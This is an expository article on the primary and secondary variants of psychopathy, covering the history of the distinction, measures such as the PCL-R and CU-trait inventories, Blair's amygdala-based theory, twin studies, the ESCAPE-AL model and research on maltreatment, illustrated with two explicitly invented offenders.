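# Primary and Secondary Psychopathy: Two Routes to Callous Behaviour

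## What the two variants are and how callousness is measured

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation, impulsivity and persistent antisocial behaviour. No psychiatric manual lists it as a separate diagnosis, but courts, prisons and researchers assess it widely. Since the 1940s, many clinicians have divided people with psychopathy into two variants. People with the primary variant have little anxiety, and the theory attributes their callousness to an inherited weakness of emotional response. People with the secondary variant are highly anxious, and the theory holds that abuse or threat changed their emotional responses. The observable pattern of uncaring behaviour, called the callous phenotype, can be much the same in both.

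Ross and Keith are invented examples of the two variants. Both are in prison for fraud and assault. Each befriended an elderly neighbour, emptied her savings account and knocked her down when she threatened to call the police. Each shrugs when a psychologist mentions her injuries. Ross tells the story in an even voice. He sleeps well, doesn't worry even about his parole hearing, and had an ordinary childhood as far as anyone can tell. Keith's account is just as cold, but he lies awake most nights, expects the other prisoners to turn on him, and has long spells of misery and rage. His stepfather beat him from the age of four, and his mother left him alone for days at a time. Their victims would describe the two men in the same way. Whether a psychologist should see two different conditions depends on what caused each man's coldness, which nobody can tell from the crime.

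### Karpman's two types and Cleckley's one

The psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman drew the distinction in papers published in 1941 and 1948. He called one form idiopathic, the medical word for a condition with no known cause, and the other symptomatic, because he took the antisocial behaviour to be a symptom of some other disorder. Kimonis (2023) writes in *The Emotionally Sensitive Child-Adverse Parenting Experiences-Allostatic (Over)Load (ESCAPE-AL) Model* that in the symptomatic type, a clinician can readily trace the behaviour to a psychological cause in the person's surroundings, and that neurosis (anxiety, depression or guilt) underlies it.

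Karpman's patient Sylvia Budd shows how he applied this. As a young child she stole, set fires, attacked other children and animals, and played truant at six. She lied habitually, felt little remorse and did not respond to punishment. Karpman blamed her mother's rejection. Her mother had tried several times to end the pregnancy, sent Sylvia at five weeks to a day nursery that neglected her, and later left her at a round-the-clock school, visiting two or three times a week. Because he could point to these events, Karpman classed the case as secondary. Kimonis notes that he described no specific anxiety symptoms in Sylvia. He conjectured that "neurotic conflicts", perhaps including unrequited love and unassuaged guilt, lay behind her rages. Karpman thus documented the history and inferred the neurosis, whereas most later researchers measure anxiety first and then ask about the history.

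Karpman's 1948 paper, *The Myth of the Psychopathic Personality*, was more radical than the later work that built on it. He argued that most patients labelled psychopathic had a neurosis or psychosis with antisocial features, that doctors should diagnose them accordingly, and that psychotherapy could help them. He coined the name "anethopathy" for the small remainder, who had virtually no conscience, guilt or generous feeling and were dominated by egoistic impulses. He judged them "as close to the constitutional as can be found". He saw no further use for the term "psychopathic personality" once patients were divided this way, and wanted psychiatry to delete it.

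He put the primary share at 15 per cent, according to *A meta-analysis of childhood maltreatment in relation to psychopathic traits* (de Ruiter, Burghart and colleagues, 2022). Modern estimates for young people do not support such an uneven split. Kimonis cites a review in which primary cases make up 13 to 41 per cent of antisocial samples and secondary cases 4 to 30 per cent, though these are shares of the whole sample, not just of people with high psychopathy scores.

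Karpman classed a case as primary, and the condition as near to constitutional, if a determined search turned up no psychological cause. This method is weak because patients forget, conceal or never learn of early neglect, so a search that stops too soon can mistake a secondary case for a primary one. Karpman also seems to have loosened the scheme later. *Maltreatment and parenting in youth with primary and secondary callous‐unemotional traits* (Todorov, Kohls and colleagues, 2024) reports that he came to think parental rejection or neglect shaped the primary form as well, although the abstract of the 1948 paper contains no such allowance. If he was right, a bad childhood is not enough to show which variant a person belongs to. Todorov and colleagues therefore want researchers to sort people by anxiety, which is a symptom, and not by maltreatment, which is a suspected cause.

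In 1941, the year of Karpman's first paper, the Georgia psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published *The Mask of Sanity*, the book from which most modern measures derive. Cleckley (1941) worked mainly from adult men in a closed hospital, and he described one condition where Karpman described two. Its core was an emotional deficit, with no remorse and a poverty of major emotions. He also listed superficial charm, extreme egocentricity, antisocial acts with no adequate motive, a failure to learn from experience, and an absence of nervousness. A patient caught in something that would frighten or shame anyone else often showed "simple insouciance" (quoted in Coelho, Araújo and colleagues, 2025, *Psychopathy*).

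Ross fits this description, but Keith fits it poorly or not at all. Cleckley's psychopath is close to Karpman's primary type, which is one reason later writers have called the primary type "true" psychopathy and the secondary type a façade or a phenocopy, meaning a copy of the outward form with a different cause. Cleckley was less committed than his successors to a particular account of the origins. He leaned towards a biological defect, but de Ruiter and colleagues quote a passage in which he doubts that it need be hereditary and suggests a subtle failure of maturation instead. A defect can be inborn without being inherited, and low anxiety does not establish that psychopathy is either.

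### The measures

Karpman and Cleckley worked from case histories. Studies that test their ideas need numerical scores, and the standard instrument for adult offenders is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (present to some extent) or 2 (fully present), for a total between 0 and 40. The manual gives an average of about 22 for North American prisoners. Roughly a fifth of them score 30 or more, the usual cut-off for psychopathy.

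That cut-off is a convention. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* (Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) notes that European samples score lower on average and cites a proposal to use 25 in German-speaking countries. A man with a total of 27 could therefore count as a psychopath in Berlin but not in Toronto. The scoring can be quite reliable. When two assistants rated the same 30 case files for the Berlin study, the intraclass correlation between their totals was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement.

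The items group into four facets. The interpersonal facet (traits such as pathological lying and manipulation) and the affective facet (shallow emotion and lack of empathy) make up Factor 1. The lifestyle facet (impulsivity and irresponsibility) and the antisocial facet (early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record) make up Factor 2. Both factors are dimensions, so everyone has a score on each.

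None of the 20 items measures anxiety, although a self-assured manner can push up the interpersonal score. A high total therefore doesn't show which variant a person has, even if he also had a harsh upbringing. De Ruiter and colleagues describe a 35-year-old violent offender whose father and brothers hit him with a broom and made him sit in a corner with hot peppers in his mouth. He is proud of his skill at manipulating people, regrets nothing, and scored 38 out of 40. He would be a secondary case by Karpman's first mark, a visible cause in the environment, but nobody can say whether he meets the second without an anxiety score.

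In children and adolescents, researchers focus on callous-unemotional (CU) traits, which are a lack of guilt, a lack of empathy and shallow emotion. Both major psychiatric classifications now let clinicians record these traits in a young person with conduct disorder, under the label "with limited prosocial emotions". The psychologist Paul Frick's Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits is a questionnaire designed specifically to measure these traits. It has 24 statements, each rated from 0 to 3, and comes in versions for the young person, a parent and a teacher.

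Some studies instead use the 50-item Youth Psychopathic traits Inventory and take the CU score from its callousness, unemotionality and remorselessness subscales, as Todorov and colleagues did. One unemotionality item reads "I usually feel calm, when other people are scared." Both people who are calm by temperament and people who are indifferent to others would agree with it. An anxious adolescent who cares nothing for others might disagree, and so score as slightly less callous than he is. The effect of one item is probably small, but it means that callousness and anxiety scores are not perfectly independent.

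Researchers usually measure trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to worry and feel distress, with a questionnaire too. In *Variants of psychopathy, and the dependence on gender, age, and ethnic background*, Zwaanswijk, van Geel and colleagues used the trait half of the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory. Respondents rate 20 statements from 1 (almost never) to 4 (almost always), which gives totals from 20 to 80. Ten statements describe anxiety ("I worry too much over something that does not really matter") and ten describe its absence ("I am a steady person"). The scorer reverses the ratings for the second ten before adding up the total. The alternative is an interview, which Todorov and colleagues used to count how many of 15 symptoms of generalised anxiety, social phobia, panic and separation anxiety each young person had.

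Fear has to be measured separately from trait anxiety because it is a reaction to present danger and passes when the danger does, whereas trait anxiety persists with or without a threat. A person can worry chronically about money and friendships and still walk calmly along a roof. Experimenters measure fear by how much a person's skin sweats, how strongly they startle or how much they avoid a threat. In a classic study, the American psychologist David Lykken paired a signal with a painful electric shock. People he classed as primary psychopaths showed weaker skin responses than ordinary volunteers or secondary psychopaths, and avoided the signal less. He also wrote a questionnaire about risky activities, such as riding an open lift to the top of an unfinished tower or fighting a forest fire.

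Many authors confuse fear with anxiety. Coelho and colleagues, for example, present Lykken's shock experiment as support for a "low-anxiety hypothesis", although a response to a shock signal is fear. The distinction matters because researchers who sort callous people into groups by trait anxiety create a difference in trait anxiety between the groups, so they cannot then report that difference as a finding. They can report a difference in startle or skin response, which they did not use to sort people.

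### Three meanings of "primary" and "secondary"

In the usage that comes from Karpman, "primary" and "secondary" refer to two groups of people. Both groups are high in psychopathy or CU traits, but they differ in anxiety. Most of the cluster studies, which use statistical software to look for groups of people with similar scores, follow this usage.

Other researchers define the variants by the PCL-R's factors, so that a high Factor 1 score means primary psychopathy and a high Factor 2 score means secondary. *Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* (2022), a study of moral judgement, derives the two variants from the two-factor model and attributes low anxiety to primary psychopathy and high anxiety to secondary. Lehmann and colleagues, including Hare, call equating the variants with the factors "simplistic". Many features that Factor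 2 covers are essential to psychopathy as clinicians describe it, and an earlier study of offenders with extreme PCL-R totals found a primary subtype with very high scores on the antisocial facet. Lehmann and colleagues still put "secondary" in inverted commas beside their sociopathic group, which they expected to score low on Factor 1 and high on Factor 2. People with that profile are impulsive and often in trouble, but they are not especially callous, and the two-route theory is meant to explain callousness.

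The third meaning comes from the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy scale, which Michael Levenson and two colleagues published in 1995 after a study of 487 Californian undergraduates. Sixteen of its 26 statements form a "primary" subscale about manipulation and lack of concern for others ("I often admire a really clever scam"). The other ten form a "secondary" subscale about impulsive and self-defeating behaviour. Neither subscale measures anxiety, although Coelho and colleagues report that Levenson's team thought anxiety was the variable most likely to distinguish the two subtypes.

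The Portuguese survey by Coelho and colleagues shows how grouping people by questionnaire scores can miss the two variants. They gave 554 adults the Levenson scale and a list of 72 possible fears online, then split each subscale at its median. The "high primary" group (98 people) scored above the median on the primary subscale alone, the "high secondary" group (135) scored above it on the secondary subscale alone, and 139 people were low on both. The high secondary group reported more fear of criticism, rejection, strangers and much else. But the comparison left out the 182 people who scored above the median on both subscales. They are the first people to examine for Karpman's variants, because both of his types combine callousness with disorderly conduct. The cutoff for a high primary score was also low, at a median of 28 on a range from 16 to 80. The finding that impulsive volunteers with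 few callous traits have more fears than other volunteers is reasonable, but it is not evidence about people like Keith.

An invented score profile for Ross and Keith illustrates how factors differ from variants. Eight PCL-R items count towards Factor 1 and ten towards Factor 2. The other two, on promiscuity and short-lived marriages, count towards neither.

| Measure | Possible range | Ross | Keith |
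| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCL-R Factor 1 | 0–16 | 14 | 14 |
| PCL-R Factor 2 | 0–20 | 17 | 17 |
| Two remaining items | 0–4 | 2 | 2 |
| PCL-R total | 0–40 | 33 | 33 |
| Trait anxiety | 20–80 | 28 | 58 |

Suppose the average trait anxiety score in their prison is 42, with a standard deviation of 10. Ross is then 1.4 standard deviations below the average and Keith 1.6 above it. In Karpman's sense, Ross is a primary psychopath because he is high on both factors and low in anxiety. Keith has the same PCL-R scores but is high in anxiety, so he is a secondary psychopath. Someone who equates factors with variants would have to call Ross both primary, because he has 14 of 16 points on Factor 1, and secondary, because he has 17 of 20 on Factor 2.

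Zwaanswijk and colleagues found profiles like these among 2,855 Dutch adolescents. One group of 302 scored high on the interpersonal, affective and lifestyle dimensions of the youth inventory and low in trait anxiety. Another 219 scored high on all three dimensions but had raised anxiety. Across the whole sample, the affective dimension, which covers callousness, was unrelated to trait anxiety.

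## The primary route: a weak response to other people's distress

Many social animals stop attacking a rival of the same species when it shows submission. In the early 1990s, the psychologist James Blair suggested that humans have a similar brake, triggered by a victim's tears or frightened face, which he called the violence inhibition mechanism. Young children seem to behave this way. According to *Cognitive-Emotional and Inhibitory Deficits as a Window to Moral Decision-Making Difficulties*, children between four and seven generally stop an attack when the victim looks sad. Blair proposed that people with psychopathy may lack this brake.

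### How distress restrains harm

To prevent harm, the mechanism has to discourage children from starting fights as well as stop fights that have already started. Suppose Ross, aged five, pushes a girl off a swing because he wants a turn, and she cries. Most children would notice her tears and feel something unpleasant. Because the feeling comes straight after the push, they would begin to connect the two. After a few such episodes, the idea of pushing someone would be unpleasant enough to hold them back, even with no adult watching. But if Ross feels nothing when the girl cries, he has no unpleasant feeling to connect with the push, and he learns that pushing gets him what he wants.

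In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair describes this as conditioning. The girl's distress is the unconditioned stimulus, which is unpleasant without any training. The act of pushing is the conditioned stimulus, which becomes unpleasant because distress keeps following it. Blair also explains why a smack from a parent would teach this poorly. A victim's distress is present nearly every time, but a smack usually comes late, and only if the parent is there. The parent is the best predictor of the smack, so the child learns to fear his father rather than to dislike hitting.

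This argument separates Blair's theory from an older one, in which fearless children grow up without a conscience because punishment doesn't frighten them. Blair and Morton (1995), in *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, even claimed that there was no evidence for moral learning through punishment, and that drawing a child's attention to the victim works better. If so, children who don't respond to victims should also gain less from parents who do this. Blair cites a 1997 study in which positive parenting was associated with less antisocial behaviour in most children, but not in those with the emotional features of psychopathy.

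Blair tested the theory with questions about right and wrong. From the age of about three, children treat hitting someone differently from breaking a convention, such as a rule about dress. If asked to imagine that there is no rule against either, they tend to say that the clothes would be acceptable but the hitting would still be wrong. Blair reasoned that only hitting has a victim whose distress makes it feel bad, so people who don't respond to distress should draw a weaker distinction, and he found that psychopathic adults did. Blair (2007) points out in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* that autistic children with marked problems in planning and control still draw the distinction, so poor abstract reasoning is an unlikely explanation. Still, the test records what people say about imaginary cases, so the missing feeling has to be inferred from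 their answers.

By 2007 Blair had made the brake part of a more general learning system. In the revised theory, the amygdala, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, links objects and actions to the good or bad outcomes that follow them, and a victim's distress is one of many bad outcomes. The amygdala sends information about the expected outcome to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, which represents that outcome while the person decides what to do.

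The revision therefore predicts problems well beyond the treatment of victims, many of which Blair lists. In some experiments where a researcher counts down to an electric shock, psychopathic offenders sweat less than most offenders as the shock approaches, and they start later. They are also worse at learning to withhold a response that brings punishment.

Blair's chapter leaves open what is wrong in the amygdala. Too little of the unpleasant signal might reach it, its cells might fire weakly in response to a normal signal, or they might fire normally but fail to strengthen the connection between act and outcome. Blair doubted that anyone would soon tell these possibilities apart, because all of them would impair the learning in much the same way. The fault cannot affect the whole amygdala, because people with psychopathy can still judge a person's state of mind from the eyes, a task in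 which the amygdala also seems to play a part.

### Understanding without being moved

Someone with a weak response to other people's distress can still notice and understand it. The adult Ross can tell the psychologist that his neighbour was terrified and in pain. He may have worked out beforehand which threat would frighten her most. But he lacks affective empathy, which means feeling something in response to another person's emotion, as distinct from knowing what the emotion is.

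Blair and Morton report this combination in psychopaths, who did well on complex tests of what other people think and feel but showed no bodily arousal in response to signs of distress. A recent review, *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, finds that poor affective empathy generally goes with psychopathy, especially with Factor 1. The evidence is mixed on whether psychopathy is also linked to difficulty knowing what others feel.

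One reason for the mixture may be that people with psychopathy, particularly as children, are also worse at naming fearful and sad expressions. This apparent failure to notice the cue may be hard to separate from a weak emotional response to it. In Blair's model, the amygdala also sends signals back to the brain's sensory areas, which makes anything with emotional meaning stand out. A child who feels little on seeing a frightened face would then pay it less attention and might become poor at recognising the expression. Faults can also begin elsewhere in the chain, as a later section explains.

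### What twins show about inheritance

Blair thought abuse was unlikely to be a basic cause of psychopathy because it is associated with a more responsive amygdala, both in animals and in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. He favoured a genetic explanation and co-wrote the study that did most to support it, *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (Viding et al., 2005). The study used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of British twins at the end of their first school year. The researchers selected the 459 same-sex pairs in which at least one child scored 1.3 standard deviations or more above the mean for CU traits.

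Their method, DeFries-Fulker extremes analysis, measures how far the twin of a very callous child falls back towards the average. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. If genes matter, an identical co-twin should stay closer to the very callous child's score than a fraternal co-twin does. Doubling the difference between identical and fraternal pairs gives the group heritability, the share of the gap between the extreme children and the population average that genes account for.

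In a later analysis of the same twins, identical co-twins of callous children without high anxiety scored on average 0.73 of the way from the population mean to those children's average, and fraternal co-twins scored 0.35 of the way. Doubling the difference of 0.38 gives a heritability of 0.76.

The 2005 study put the heritability of CU traits at 67 per cent. Viding and colleagues then divided the antisocial children by their CU scores. According to the summary in *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins*, genes accounted for 81 per cent of the antisocial behaviour in children with high CU traits and 30 per cent in the rest. The shared environment, meaning the non-genetic influences that make children in one home alike, mattered only for the children with lower CU scores.

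Later estimates depend on age and on who does the rating. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs between the ages of 7 and 16. Heritability was 76.5 per cent for the children's starting level but 43.6 per cent for how their scores changed. Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, analysed parents' ratings of 5,092 pairs at 16. Genes explained 58 per cent of the variation in a general CU factor, and the shared environment explained 26 per cent. All these children were in Britain's Twins Early Development Study, so the papers are not independent replications. But *Elucidating the role of negative parenting in the genetic v. environmental influences* also found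 moderate heritability for psychopathic traits in 1,842 adult twins. Those who remembered harsher parenting were more manipulative, erratic and antisocial, but not more callous.

Genes clearly matter, then, but a heritability of 67 per cent describes differences across a population, not the share of Ross's callousness that is genetic. It also doesn't show how the genes act, because the raters judged everyday conduct and nobody measured how a child's body reacted to someone crying. Genes could give the same twin results by making children inattentive to faces, indifferent to punishment, or difficult in ways that provoked harsh treatment. A heritable trait can also change. Viding and McCrory (2017), in *Understanding the development of psychopathy*, prefer to speak of a "developmental risk" in children because the features are not fixed.

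The two-route theory predicts that genes matter more for callous people who are calm than for those who are anxious, so high heritability alone is not enough to support it. Humayun, Kahn and colleagues looked for this difference in the same twins (*Callous-Unemotional Traits and Anxiety in a Community Sample of 7-Year-Olds*, 2013). Heritability was 0.75 among high-CU children without high anxiety and 0.66 among those with it. The second estimate is based on only 119 children and has a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.95, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The two groups didn't differ in harsh parenting either.

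This result counts against the theory, but less strongly than it seems to. Few children in an ordinary sample suffer severe abuse, and the study measured harsh discipline at age four with two questions, one on smacking and one on shouting. It may have included very few children like Keith. Still, the result suggests that many callous, anxious children need no special environmental explanation.

### Do people with psychopathy respond less?

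If the primary route is common, people with higher psychopathy scores should have weaker emotional responses. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) found no such relationship. It mainly tested whether clinical ratings and self-report questionnaires give different results, so it was limited to studies that had used both on the same adults. Of the 80 studies that otherwise qualified, only two had reported both. The team wrote to the researchers behind the other 78, which brought the total to eight studies with 131 effect sizes, mostly from male offenders.

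The table gives the pooled correlations. A negative value means that people with higher psychopathy scores responded less or did worse on emotional tasks.

| Score | All measures (95% interval) | Clinical rating | Self-report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total psychopathy | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.09) | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Factor 1 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Factor 2 | −0.03 (−0.12 to 0.06) | −0.04 | −0.02 |

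None of these differs reliably from zero, and the clinical and self-report figures don't differ reliably from each other. The Factor 1 result is the most surprising, because that factor includes shallow emotion and lack of empathy.

However, few of the tasks came close to measuring Blair's second step, the unpleasant feeling at someone else's distress, so a person could do well on most of them without having that feeling. Three studies asked people to identify emotions, two tested impulsive choice, two asked people to regulate their feelings, and one paired a signal with something unpleasant and asked people to rate the signal. Eisenbarth and colleagues left out bodily and brain measures because so few studies had them.

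This doesn't help the revised theory, which is about reward and punishment in general. It predicts poor results on gambling tasks and on naming fearful faces, and the pooled data include both. The null result is a reason to doubt that psychopathy involves a broad emotional deficit, but it is much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about victims.

Eisenbarth and colleagues do not report that any of the eight studies separated low-anxiety from high-anxiety people. If psychopathy went with weak responses in calm offenders and strong ones in anxious offenders, the two would cancel out in a mixed sample. The individual effects ranged from moderately negative to moderately positive, as cancelling would produce, but very different tasks across the eight studies would also produce that range.

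### Is low anxiety part of the same weakness?

Blair's revised theory gives a reason to expect callous people to be fearless. If the amygdala attaches unpleasant feelings to all kinds of actions and signals, a weakness there would reduce both the fear of a shock and the response to a victim's distress. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* makes the stronger claim that psychopathy disables only fear and leaves anger, disgust and excitement intact. The evidence on felt fear is less clear. Eisenbarth and colleagues note that earlier reviews found no overall difference in fear levels, and in the Portuguese survey by Coelho and colleagues, people high only on the primary subscale were about as afraid of most things as people low on both subscales.

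Trait anxiety is less closely related to the theory than fear is. Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2015), in *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*, measured both in 29 violent offenders at Grendon, an English prison run as a therapeutic community. The men named the emotions on photographed faces and filled in the Levenson scale, which the researchers divided into callous, egocentric and antisocial traits.

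Men who were more callous were worse at recognising fear. Each standard deviation increase in callousness went with about two fewer correct answers on the 20 scored fearful faces. But callousness did not predict trait anxiety. Anxiety was lower in men who were more egocentric and higher in those who were more antisocial, a pattern that also appeared in 285 students. Fear recognition had practically no correlation with anxiety.

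Twenty-nine men is a very small sample, the callous subscale has only four items, and recognising fear is not the same as feeling it. Larger studies have found similar results, though. Among the Dutch adolescents of the previous section, callousness was unrelated to trait anxiety. In the British twin sample, Humayun and colleagues found that callous children without high anxiety averaged 0.16 standard deviations below the mean on the anxiety scale, while the comparison children averaged 0.24 below. The callous children were therefore no less anxious than the comparison children, even with the most anxious callous children excluded.

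So low trait anxiety is probably a separate trait, tied more closely to self-importance than to callousness. Low fear of immediate danger may well share a cause with the weak response to victims' distress, but the evidence is mixed. A child could inherit both a weak response to distress and a tendency to worry, and grow up to look like Keith even if his stepfather didn't cause his coldness.

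## The secondary route: callousness acquired under abuse and threat

According to the secondary theory, Keith was born able to feel for other people, and his stepfather's violence changed him. If so, a crying playmate would have upset him at three, before the beatings began, but not a few years later. Researchers have proposed several accounts of this change, and they disagree about whether the feeling is still there.

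### What abuse might do to feeling

In *Without Conscience or Without Active Conscience*, Porter (1996) distinguished people who never had a conscience from people whose conscience was developing normally until trauma shut it off. As Kimonis summarises his theory, repeated maltreatment by a parent makes a child extremely anxious and depressed, and the child copes by dissociating, which means detaching feelings from thoughts and actions. Dissociating stunts the growth of empathy. Porter compared the result to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and wanted to reclassify secondary psychopathy as a dissociative disorder.

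If he was right, people with the secondary variant should have more dissociative symptoms than people with the primary variant. Kimonis reports that research has largely not shown this consistently. One exception is a 2018 study by Cecil and colleagues, in which anxious high-risk young people with CU traits had more dissociative symptoms than calm ones.

The psychologists Kerig and Becker proposed a related theory, which they called acquired callousness. A child who can't get away from a violent parent learns to numb his own fear and sadness, and keeps doing so outside the home. Seeing someone else in tears normally arouses some of the same feelings, so a child who has numbed them would presumably be unmoved by a victim too. He would resemble Ross, who was never moved by other people's distress in the first place.

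Bennett and Kerig found some support for this among delinquent youths. The secondary group reported more numbing of fear and sadness than the primary group, and were less clear about what they felt. But Todorov and colleagues list this study among those that sorted young people by maltreatment or post-traumatic stress, and numbing is itself a symptom of PTSD, so the difference may partly reflect how the researchers formed the groups.

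The theory also has to explain how someone can be numb and highly anxious at once. Perhaps the body still reacts but the person can't tell what he is feeling. The anxious group in Cecil's study had more difficulty identifying and describing their emotions, so Keith might talk coldly about the assault while his heart races.

In 1995 Linda Mealey proposed that sociopathy, her term for chronic and remorseless antisocial behaviour, is a strategy for getting on in life that doesn't require any emotional injury. According to the summary in *Commentary on Linda Mealey (1995), The sociobiology of sociopathy* (Stoltenberg, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues, 1997), natural selection keeps the strategy in the population but favours it less as it becomes more common. Cheating works well while most people are trusting, and less well as cheats multiply and others grow wary. In Mealey's account, some people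 develop the strategy because they are genetically disposed to it, and others because their circumstances give them little chance of succeeding honestly.

Each theory suggests different signs for a clinician to look for in Keith. If Porter is right, Keith should show signs of dissociation. If Kerig and Becker are right, his fear and sadness should have begun to dull when the abuse started. If Mealey is right, his coldness should depend on what he stands to gain from it, and he need not show dissociation, emotional dulling or anxiety.

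None of these accounts explains why abuse so rarely has this effect. Kimonis cites estimates that between 10 and 36 per cent of children are maltreated by a parent, yet only a small minority of these children become both callous and highly anxious.

### The ESCAPE-AL model

Kimonis designed her model to fill that gap. It is named after its main steps: Emotionally Sensitive Child, Adverse Parenting Experiences and Allostatic (Over)Load.

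The secondary route begins with a child who reacts quickly and intensely to small events and takes a long time to calm down. As a baby, he cries a lot and is hard to soothe. Kimonis thinks this sensitivity is present from birth and may be partly genetic. A placid brother of Keith's might have come through the same childhood unhappy but not callous.

The child's outbursts then wear his parents down. Parents of such children describe "walking on eggshells", and some become angrier, colder or more violent, which upsets the child further. He can't calm down by turning to a parent for comfort, as most frightened children can, because the parent is what frightens him.

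Each frightening episode activates the hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis, the hormonal system that releases cortisol. Short bursts help the body cope, but constant activation causes wear and tear, known as allostatic load. In allostatic overload, the system can no longer regain balance. Kimonis argues that this damage produces the callousness, along with aggression and impulsivity. She disagrees with Kerig and Becker, who think the child learns to be numb.

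This last step is the least developed. Kimonis points to the effects of chronic stress on several parts of the brain, including the amygdala, and writes that an altered stress system "may phenotypically express" as the callous and antisocial profile. But she doesn't explain why the damage would reduce concern for other people in particular, when it could just as well leave a child depressed or fearful.

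The evidence for the earlier steps is incomplete too. In one disadvantaged group, babies who reacted strongly to frustration and novelty at six months had higher CU traits in their first year of school, but the researchers did not separate the variants. Fanti and Kimonis separated them at age three. Children with the secondary variant were more likely than ordinary children to have had a difficult temperament in their first six months, but no more likely than children with the primary variant or children with conduct problems alone. This is a problem for the model, because early sensitivity is supposed to distinguish the secondary variant.

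It is also uncertain whether parents become harsher in the way the model describes. Kimonis cites a 2021 study by Bégin and colleagues as evidence that parents of children with the secondary variant grow harsher or colder over time, relative to parents of children with the primary variant. Todorov and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that parents in both groups were equally negative and showed equally little warmth. Both readings could be correct if parenting changed differently over time in the two groups but was similar overall.

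The order of the steps in Kimonis's account implies a timetable for the hormonal changes, though Kimonis doesn't set one out. Sensitive infants should have strong cortisol responses before much damage occurs. Signs of a disordered stress system should appear later, mainly in children whose parents mistreat them. By adolescence, cortisol should be out of balance with DHEA, another hormone that the body releases under stress. DHEA helps the stress system settle, so a high ratio of cortisol to DHEA suggests prolonged stress without enough protection.

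The findings fit this sequence loosely:

- At 15 months, infants with higher resting cortisol showed more intense distress during a frightening task. They were also more likely to have both conduct problems and high CU traits when they started school.
- At 15 years, morning cortisol was lower in the young people whom Fanti and Kimonis had placed in the secondary group at age three than in the primary group or in ordinary children.
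- In young offenders, afternoon cortisol did not differ between groups. But among 232 incarcerated adolescents with an average age of nearly 17, the secondary group had a higher cortisol-to-DHEA ratio than any other antisocial group.

These results could come from a system that overreacts in infancy and then wears out. However, each study measured different children at different times of day, and the infant study did not separate the variants. There is also evidence against this explanation. Among antisocial children at a clinic, those with a chemical modification of a stress-hormone receptor gene that other research links to early maltreatment had more anxiety and related problems, and higher morning cortisol.

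If both high and low cortisol count as signs of damage, the model is very hard to refute. A proper test would follow the same children from infancy to see whether the hormonal change came after the maltreatment and before the callousness.

### How closely maltreatment and callousness go together

All these accounts predict that maltreated children will be more callous on average. *Association between childhood maltreatment and callous-unemotional traits in youth* (Todorov, Devine and De Brito, 2023) pooled 29 studies with 9,894 participants aged 3 to 18. The correlation between maltreatment and CU traits was 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24), and it rose to 0.23 after a correction for the unreliability of the questionnaires. Even at 0.23, maltreatment statistically accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in CU traits.

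Neglect was as closely associated with callousness as violence was. The correlations were 0.23 for physical neglect, 0.21 for emotional neglect, 0.22 for emotional abuse and 0.17 for physical abuse. The correlation for sexual abuse was 0.07, not reliably different from zero, though victims often keep sexual abuse secret. If threat were the only cause, we would not expect neglect to be this closely associated with callousness.

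Maltreatment is also associated with problems other than callousness. Todorov and colleagues compare its association with callousness to the results of earlier meta-analyses, in which maltreatment had a correlation of 0.17 to 0.29 with depressive disorders, 0.17 to 0.25 with anxiety disorders and 0.21 with substance abuse. Maltreatment seems to be a general risk to mental health, so a theory of the secondary route needs another factor, such as Kimonis's sensitive temperament, to explain why a particular child becomes callous.

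Todorov and colleagues also planned to compare the variants, but most of the studies had used maltreatment to assign people to the secondary group, so the comparison would have been circular.

Across the 11 studies with usable anxiety scores, maltreatment and CU traits were more closely correlated in samples with higher average anxiety (p = 0.04). This agrees with the two-route theory, but because the comparison is between samples, it doesn't show that callousness was more closely related to maltreatment in the more anxious people within each sample. Clinic and prison samples also had stronger correlations than community samples, and they may simply have contained more anxious people.

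### Callous youths with and without anxiety

A direct comparison has to sort young people by anxiety first and then ask about maltreatment, as Todorov and colleagues did in their 2024 study. They recruited 885 young people with conduct disorder and 946 typically developing ones, aged 9 to 18, from across Europe. Of those with conduct disorder, 195 had high CU traits and low anxiety, and 102 had high levels of both. Some participants filled in the Childhood Trauma Questionnaire, which has five scales, each scored from 5 to 25. The table gives the average scores, with group sizes in brackets.

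| Scale | Primary (62) | Secondary (42) | Conduct disorder, low CU traits and low anxiety (137) | Typically developing (362) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical abuse | 6.60 | 7.40 | 6.39 | 5.26 |
| Emotional abuse | 8.77 | 9.57 | 8.03 | 6.38 |
| Sexual abuse | 5.50 | 5.69 | 6.01 | 5.12 |
| Physical neglect | 7.58 | 7.93 | 7.19 | 6.05 |
| Emotional neglect | 11.89 | 11.83 | 10.77 | 7.95 |

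Both callous groups reported more physical and emotional abuse and neglect than typically developing youths, but they did not differ reliably from each other on any scale. The groups were so small that the study was likely to detect only differences of more than about half a standard deviation. The secondary group scored 0.8 points higher than the primary group on both physical and emotional abuse, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, and a true difference of that size would usually go undetected. The two groups' average scores for emotional neglect were almost identical.

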